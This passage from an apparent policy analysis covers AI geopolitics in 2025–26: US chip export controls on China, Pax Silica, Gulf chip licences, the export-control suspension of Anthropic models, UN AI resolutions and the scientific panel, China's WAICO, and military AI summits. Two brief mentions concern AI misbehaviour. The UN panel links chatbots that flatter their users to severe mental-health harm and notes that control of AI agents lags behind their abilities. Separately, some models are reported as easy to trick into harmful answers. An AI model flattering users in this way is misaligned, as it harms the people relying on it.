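Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to be legal but were otherwise close to its best products. Chinese developers bought them for about a year. In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on data exchange and judged chips by their computing power and their computing power per unit of area, which brought both models under the controls. It also began requiring licences for exports to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi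 Arabia, because officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China.

The Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States in January 2023, but none of the three governments published it. Japan began licensing exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands extended its licensing to more of ASML's machines in September. Neither named China in its rules. The three governments coordinated their controls, but each used its own law and kept its own list. The lists left gaps, and Chinese factories went on buying large numbers of ASML's older machines.

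The Biden administration made its most ambitious attempt to control chip exports in January 2025, days before leaving office. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and everyone else would get a quota. Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies were in the middle tier. Industry and several partner governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The administration took another eighteen months to formally repeal most of it.

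### The H200 licences

Trump eased the controls on China in December 2025. After reaching an agreement with Xi, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which had presumed it would refuse such sales, began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included limiting a supplier's sales to China to half of what it had shipped to American customers, requiring buyers to screen their own customers, and having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

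By 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the companies had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Around 30% were for four companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese armed forces. But three of them, including Alibaba, were not on the Pentagon's list when they got their licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

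Few of these chips reached China, largely because Beijing held them back. By May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy them but pulled out after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In August China let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. Both companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without explanation, while about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

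### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, but a scandal helped to change that. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of the controls, resigned on 12 November amid reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, though Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company or national secrets (Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026)). The reports also drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computers Chinese companies used remotely. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed over possible diversion of chips to China.

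Within days the Commerce Department issued a new rule. Its announcement specified that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took as a sign of a split between agencies. It took effect on 19 November and made three main changes:

1. Suppliers and data centre operators anywhere need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Leading developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips.
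2. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.
3. Foreign factories face stricter checks before making advanced chips that Chinese companies have designed. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments while they waited for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

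In early December 2026, the H200 was still the best American AI chip that a Chinese company could buy, but Nvidia was not delivering it. Renting better chips abroad on a large scale required American permission. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had called for no further restrictions on the older chips. The public could comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

### Pax Silica

Export controls keep technology away from China, while Pax Silica is meant to make its members less dependent on China for everything else that AI requires, from minerals to shipping. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven initial signatories of its declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India, the Philippines,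 Finland, Sweden and Norway had joined by the summer.

Ten more signatories joined around the June summit in Washington, bringing the total to 24: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. ITIF counted 25 by August. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement with the United States, which meant the other members did not have to sign alongside a government that most of them do not recognise.

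The declaration asks rather little of its members. It encourages them to "partner on strategic stacks" of the supply chain, meaning the layers from mineral refining and energy through chips to frontier models. Members also agree to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to protect sensitive technology from undue outside access or control. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to be binding like one. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but he still thinks it is well placed to do its job.

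Members get some benefits for signing. The Emirati minister who signed said in The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) that membership would speed up American security reviews of his country's investments. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department has also offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up trusted shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama.

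In November ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces it. The signatories, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, called themselves "aligned partners" in the declaration and did not mention democracy or human rights.

They could hardly have done so credibly, because the V-Dem Institute classifies seven of the 23 countries that had signed the first declaration by June as autocracies: the Emirates, Qatar, Singapore, Kazakhstan, El Salvador, the Philippines and, more disputably, India.

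### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Since 2023, the Gulf monarchies had been among the countries that needed licences, partly because of their ties to China. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove the equipment and sold the shares. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

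Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025 and announced much larger deals. American and Emirati companies would build a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest in the world. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Nvidia also agreed to supply chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000. Both monarchies promised huge investments in the United States.

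Washington licensed far fewer chips for the two companies. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are much more powerful than the H200. The department made its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

It is hard to say whether the companies have met the terms, because the department did not publish them in detail and export licences are normally confidential. The public learned how many chips Chinese companies had permission to buy only because the chairman of a congressional committee used a legal power to release the figures. G42 announced its own assurance framework for Pax Silica in February 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), but this is only the company's plan for proving that it complies.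 The break with Huawei is better evidence, because it involved giving something up.

### Regime type, alignment and the fear of diversion

The table compares six countries, using V-Dem's classification of their governments.

| Country | Government | Tie to the United States | Access to the best American AI chips, December 2026 | Signed Pax Silica by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | Rival | None; older H200 under licence | No |
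| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Security partner | Under licence | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | Security partner | Under licence | No |
| Singapore | Autocracy | Security partner | Under licence since November | Yes |
| Thailand | Electoral autocracy | Treaty ally | Under licence since November | No |
| Canada | Democracy | Treaty ally | No general licence requirement | No |

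Regime type does not explain why Washington refused chips to China but not to the Emirates, since both are autocracies. Alignment with the United States explains that difference better, but it does not explain who faced the new licence requirement. The requirement applied to Thailand, which has a defence treaty with the United States, and to Singapore, which signed the San Francisco Declaration within a day of it. It also applied to Brazil, a democracy. Officials cited one reason for all five countries, the risk that chips would be diverted to China.

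Pax Silica's standard of alignment is also loose. Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, yet it was welcome in Pax Silica, presumably because it has minerals. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the group, calls it a "coalition of capabilities", which seems fair.

The AI Diffusion Rule is the best evidence that regime type affected access to US chips, since all eighteen favoured partners were democracies. But being a democracy was not enough, as Poland and India were excluded, and the administration that wrote the rule left office before it took effect. The Gulf agreements are also hard to interpret because the monarchies brought so much money. A poorer autocracy with equally close ties to Washington might have got less.

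In talks with China, American officials can't easily argue that an autocracy is by nature unfit to have advanced AI, because they have licensed exports of the necessary chips to two absolute monarchies. They object to China mainly because it is a military rival. That objection may be just as hard to overcome, but it depends on how the two governments treat each other as well as on how China is governed.

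### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which US allies were already using. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that a product needs a licence. The letter barred access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate Americans from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

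According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic said the government had not explained its security concern in detail. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The suspension was brief, and by the end of June the department had authorised release to selected trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

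The order treated a British scientist the same as a Chinese one. Cameron Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that it branded allies as adversaries and would push them to act like adversaries. He compared it to 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Europeans looked for other suppliers, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen called the loss of Anthropic's models "another wake-up call" for Europe, and Kerry counted some 46 countries already paying for their own AI projects.

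Yet the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on the EU's behalf on 25 June, thirteen days after the order. Europeans were annoyed, but they stayed in the alliance's supply chain, and for now they have no better alternative. The declaration is also non-binding, so signing it required little of them. The signature doesn't settle whether Kerry's warning is right, because the warning is about how allies will spend money over the next ten years.

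The November rule may cause similar resentment in Asia. An American cloud company in Singapore can receive chips under the rule's exemption, subject to reporting, while a Singaporean competitor needs a licence. Singapore reacted mildly, saying it was studying the measure and talking to American officials.

### Whether the controls help or hinder talks with China

Some people see the controls as leverage because they expect China to bargain for hardware it cannot yet make. Drexel made a version of this argument after the Bletchley Park summit. The race model of Roussel and colleagues gives it mixed support. Controls are intended to widen the gap between the United States and China. In the model, a wider gap weakens the incentive to race, but it can also leave only the state that is behind still racing.

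Xi's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that the controls give him a reason to keep talking. Three days after the new rule came out, he met Trump in Shenzhen and greeted him at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV, in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, that Beijing needed to stop the controls from escalating and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so. The two leaders also reached their understanding on military AI at that meeting.

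It is less clear that the United States has gained anything on AI safety from its leverage over chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. On that account, the United States was already using its leverage to secure minerals. The understanding on military AI required China to concede little, because it had been calling for human control of AI since 2023.

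Leverage also works only if the other side wants what is on offer. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing told its companies to hold back from buying it, though they were eager to use better chips abroad. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Most likely, China's companies want American computing power and its government does not want them to depend on it. If so, offering more H200s would give Washington very little leverage, while offering to relax the limits on renting might give it more.

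The opposing argument is that controls destroy the trust that negotiation needs. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the November rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. This is weak evidence because governments respond this way to most sanctions. China's attendance record is evidence against the argument. It came to Bletchley Park two weeks after controls were tightened in October 2023, and Xi received Trump in the same week as the new rule.

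The US government routes H200s through American territory to collect its share of the sales, and Engadget reports that Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. If they distrust a chip that Chinese companies have asked to buy, they will probably also distrust the reporting chips that researchers have proposed for verification. The controls might therefore make a verified agreement harder to reach, even if they don't stop the meetings. The suspicion also has other causes, including decades of American espionage.

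Washington's handling of its chip controls may have done further damage. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that, despite its earlier advice, the Commerce Department now maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably worry that the United States would later reinterpret an AI agreement in the same way.

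Before he resigned, Huang made a different case against the controls, telling an interviewer that they were a mistake and that anyone who cared about AI safety had to open a dialogue with China, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*. He had an interest in selling chips, but his prediction that the controls would strengthen Chinese competitors deserves attention, because the United States loses its leverage once China can make the chips it needs. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% the day after the new rule came out. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the United States has time to trade access to chips for something, although it has not said what it would want on AI safety.

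The trade truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain American licences or risk losing future supplies.

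## The United Nations and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Most countries make no advanced chips and build no frontier models, so they have little say in US licensing or Pax Silica. In the United Nations General Assembly, each of them has one vote, the same as the United States or China, and no host can exclude it.

### Two resolutions, each backed by the rival

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. American diplomats had drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. Chinese diplomats drafted the next one, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote.

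The texts overlap a good deal, since both call for richer countries to help poorer ones acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. The American text also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, and encourages developers to assess risks before release. The Chinese text is nearly all about the gap between rich and poor countries. It calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which looks like a complaint about export controls, much like Wu Zhaohui's remark at Bletchley Park.

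Each government therefore endorsed a sentence that its rival could quote against it. This carried little risk because such resolutions are only recommendations, which leaves Beijing to judge whether its own surveillance respects human rights and Washington to judge whether its own chip rules discriminate.

Both texts also cover only non-military AI, which left out the subject most likely to cause disagreement. The Assembly votes on weapons separately. The emphasis on development won the support of the other members. More than two-thirds of the Assembly's members belong to the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and few of them would oppose a promise of help. But neither resolution contains a warning of catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley Declaration. The American text mostly treats unsafe AI as a threat to development and human rights.

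### The scientific panel and the vote on its members

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad UN programme that includes the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact they promised a scientific panel on AI and a worldwide dialogue about governing it. Diplomats then negotiated the terms for eleven months, and the UN General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325.

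The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research rather than doing their own, and write one summary report a year that should inform policy without prescribing it. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss that report and compare their policies, and companies, scientists and campaigners also attend. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may address military AI.

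The consensus ended when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, picked 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants and asked the Assembly to appoint them together. In February 2026 it did so by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate objected to the panel itself, calling it an overreach and saying that governing AI was not the UN's business. Two of the 40 members were American. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian, and Tunisia also abstained. More than 70 countries did not vote.

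China and Russia voted in favour, but so did most American allies in Europe and Asia. The vote divided the United States from its allies more than it divided democracies from autocracies. The American position had changed a great deal with the administration. Two years earlier, the United States had been the country asking the Assembly to take an interest in AI.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN members.

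The United States sent a working-level speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She talked about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Her presence was still more than one might have expected after the February vote. The European Union also sent an official rather than a politician, Roberto Viola, the director-general of the Commission's technology department. He wanted a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

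The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, presented its first report. The panel found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

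The panel made no recommendation based on that last finding, though one seemed a natural next step. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs thought that policy advice would politicise a body meant to supply evidence. The resolution's terms also weighed against giving such advice. The decision seems sensible, given that the most powerful member had just voted against the panel's existence and would have treated any advice as proof of overreach. But it leaves the harder work of settling policy to the Dialogue, which has no power to decide anything.

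Before the session, the organisers spent six months gathering views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first.

This doesn't show that governments think AI is harmless. Most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, so they can do little about a dangerous model made in California or Hangzhou, but they can train civil servants and ask for cheaper computing. Chatham House similarly argues that developing countries put access ahead of rules because they depend on technology from the United States or China. The ranking still matters for diplomacy, because a state that wants most of the world's governments on its side in a discussion of AI should offer them help. China had been preparing an offer for a year.

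The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has authorised no sessions after that, but the panel's mandate lasts three years, so the panel could outlast the forum it was set up to inform.

### The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva session opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Guterres attended. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, signed for China and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Vladimir Putin's office, for Russia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs'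 *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the signatories by region. The table further divides them by whether voters can remove their rulers in free elections, the test used earlier to classify India as a democracy.

| Region | Voters can remove the government | They cannot, or the contest is badly unfair |
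|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia (13) | Indonesia, Malaysia | Cambodia, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa (10) | Kenya, Lesotho, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Mozambique |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (4) | Brazil | Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (2) | None | Belarus, Serbia |

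That makes eight democracies and 21 autocracies. Pakistan and Serbia are the hardest to classify, because opposition parties there win many votes in elections that the authorities tilt in their own favor. The autocracies have little in common. Laos and Cuba are one-party states, Oman is a monarchy, and the army dominates Myanmar.

No member of the G7 or the European Union is on the list of signatories. A third of the signatories are African, though some experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise remarked on how few African countries had joined.

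Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, Wang was referring to 38 founders. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's population, but the true figure is closer to 40%. More than two-fifths of those people are Chinese.

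### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article and reports that it limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation is to widen access to the technology, match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, encourage open-source development, and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Members are also meant to address AI's risks together, but the functions Magliveras lists don't include testing models or inspecting developers.

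WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, has a secretariat and a council in which every member has one vote. The council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members are present. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and at a meeting of that size 18 votes would pass a decision if nobody abstained. China has no veto, so the other members could in theory outvote it.

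China's influence is more likely to come from preparing decisions than from voting on them. In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, Sytnik (2026), who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, observes that equal votes do not give members an equal part in this preparation. The agreement sets no order for rotating the chair among regions and provides for no permanent body of independent scientists. If the council approves, WAICO can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on any one donor's share and no requirement to publish the sums. Disputes go to consultation, and arbitration is not compulsory.

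Magliveras thinks that WAICO could eventually produce binding rules on AI, perhaps as principles adopted by its council, and that the UN would then have to pay attention. That seems unlikely for an organisation whose stated task is to align and coordinate. A member that disliked a rule could also leave with a year's notice.

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China's foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's prime minister then signed a decree accepting the agreement, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November.

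No third country is known to have followed. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement came into force on 26 November, but this is probably a confusion with the Russian decree, for which the article gives the same date. WAICO therefore had 38 founders in early December but may not have legally existed.

Magliveras worries about the low threshold because a council of three members could hold a valid meeting with two. He thinks one vote would then be enough, but a two-thirds majority of two voters requires both to agree. Even so, if only one country besides China and Russia ratified soon, those two could make decisions on their own in the name of a world organisation.

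### A service to poorer countries or a rival bloc

Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South (loosely, the world's developing countries). Guterres gave him some support, calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and saying that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

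According to Sytnik, Beijing backed its rhetoric at the launch with promises of 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI set up with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. A government worried about cyclones might reasonably sign up for MAZU without having any view on who should lead the world in AI.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies in Slovakia, doubts that writing rules is WAICO's main purpose. In the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she describes it as mostly a way to group together things China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through models and equipment more than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety if it encouraged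 stricter testing, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful answers than Western ones.

In the same collection of comments, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, sees WAICO as a parallel institution. He thinks China doesn't need it to replace existing bodies, only to bring officials together, train them and circulate standards until state control of information looks like ordinary good practice, which members can then defend elsewhere. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's journal, noted that none of the statements on WAICO it examined discussed human rights. By contrast, China had accepted language on human rights at Bletchley Park and in the American resolution of 2024.

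The United States has treated WAICO as a bloc. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning 35 partner governments that they could not stay in Pax Silica while belonging to initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. The Indian Express carried the report in August as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Reuters could not establish when Washington intended to send the letter or whether officials might change it first.

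Sytnik notes that the WAICO agreement allows members to join other groups. WAICO is therefore not yet a bloc, if a bloc is a group that makes its members choose between it and others, but it could become one if Beijing began to attach conditions to its help. The American draft would make Pax Silica more like a bloc. Bangladesh has chosen to be an observer at WAICO, and Singapore, which has signed the Pax Silica declaration, is still considering China's invitation, so some governments think joining WAICO might have drawbacks.

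For now, Blablová's account fits the evidence best, because the promised services are concrete and the rules don't exist. But the services may be less generous than they sound, since much of what China offers poorer countries is models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in the same article that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. Such restrictions would show whether WAICO members get anything that outsiders can't.

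### Russia and the BRICS countries

Russia builds no models near the frontier, and Western sanctions limit what it can buy, so it has good reason to prefer forums where it has an equal vote, provided they cannot dictate its domestic policy. In September 2024 it tried to amend the Pact for the Future to say that the UN must not intervene in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The Congo Republic, speaking for African states, moved that the General Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. China abstained. Russia had underestimated how much developing countries wanted the Pact.

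Russia has been more cooperative since then, voting for the scientific panel and joining WAICO. It has also promoted its views through BRICS, a group founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China that now has eleven members. In December 2024 Putin announced a network linking AI associations in BRICS and other countries. The following July, BRICS leaders issued a statement in which they placed the UN at the centre of AI governance and defended each state's right to set its own AI regulations.

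BRICS members, though, are split over China's organisation. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa have signed the agreement, but Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. The declaration from the BRICS summit in Delhi in September 2026 welcomed China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which 29 countries had founded the day before that conference opened. India itself wants to speak for the developing world, and Sytnik thinks it would join only if members had real influence over decisions. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and may raise the matter then.

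The Russian adviser, writing in the national newspaper Kommersant, recommends that Moscow treat WAICO as one option among several and keep talking to other leading AI countries. If she is typical, Russians worry about depending on Chinese technology much as Europeans worry about depending on American technology.

### Everyone in the room, or only a few

The UN is slow because it is a forum of 193 countries. Two scientific reviews allow a fairly direct comparison, because Bengio led one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a report in November 2023, and Bengio's team published an interim version six months later. The UN promised its panel in September 2024 and received a first report 21 months later, after negotiating the panel's terms, inviting applications and holding a vote.

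The extra time gave the panel more legitimacy, because the Assembly appointed its members from every region of the world, whereas Britain chose Bengio itself. A minister in Nairobi who suspects that AI safety is a way of keeping Africa behind has less reason to dismiss the panel's findings. But this legitimacy had limited value, since it did not persuade the United States, which has by far the most computing power.

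Universal forums also tend to agree on less. Chatham House doubts that any forum could get the two main powers to accept enforceable rules at present. Even in a smaller forum, the United States would see no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China could not accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods.

Small groups don't always produce more, either. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, negotiated an AI treaty with the United States, Canada, Japan and a few others. Unlike the earlier declarations, the treaty would legally bind the states that ratify it, according to a study of the talks by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. To reach consensus, the negotiators exempted national security and let each state choose how to apply the treaty to private companies. It opened for signature in September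 2024, and Magliveras found in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it. The network of safety institutes, which has no treaty, ran its first joint test within six months of the decision to create it.

Whether a small club or a universal body is better depends on how many countries have to act. Limiting the training of the most powerful models requires action by perhaps two governments and a dozen companies, and the other 191 UN members can add little except pressure. Rules about reporting AI accidents or keeping downloaded models away from terrorists need wider membership, because the accident or the terrorist could be anywhere, including countries a small club might leave out, such as Pakistan or Kenya.

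A UN event may give China a way to cooperate on AI testing even though it is not in the institutes' network. In the same week as the Dialogue, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency, held a summit where a Chinese government research academy invited organisations everywhere to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Any Western institute could accept the invitation without admitting China to the network.

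In the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant compared the UN to an orchestra conductor because its role is to coordinate existing bodies, not create new ones. But the group doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance until the United States and China cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when a model that anyone can download causes an incident.

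## Military AI: the summits, the American declaration and the weapons talks

The UN's scientific panel on AI, its Global Dialogue and China's new organisation all leave out military AI. Since 2023 governments have addressed it through a series of summits, a declaration written by the United States, and talks in Geneva on weapons that choose their own targets. The summits' hosts decide whom to invite, and any government may sign the American declaration. Russia has a right to take part in the Geneva talks and can block any text on its own.

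### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley Park summit. Dutch officials said they had invited China because it was a key player in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *International conference on the use of AI in the military*. TechSpot reported that they did not invite Russia. At the summit, Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra accused Russia of breaking humanitarian law in Ukraine "in the most brutal way".

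Both the United States and China endorsed the resulting Call to Action, but sources differ on how many countries did so in total. Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, said more than 60 had. Four months later he and the defence minister told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), that more than 50 of the 80 delegations had. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 countries, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

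The Call to Action (REAIM 2023) has 25 points and contains little that a military would object to. In about half of the points, governments "recognise" something or "invite" someone to do something. The closest they come to a promise is that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. They also note that an army could fall behind by adopting AI too late and cause accidents by adopting it too early.

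South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 61 states supported the summit's Blueprint for Action. They included the United States but not China, which had sent a delegation and joined the ministers' discussion (Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024)). India and Israel also attended without signing. The organisers again left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

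The Blueprint included a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans*, 2024). China probably did not object to this principle, since Xi Jinping agreed to much the same thing with Joe Biden two months later. It may instead have declined to endorse the Blueprint because the new text was, as government representatives described it, more action-oriented (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). China had done the same on civilian AI, endorsing the general Bletchley Declaration but not the more specific ministerial statement in Seoul.

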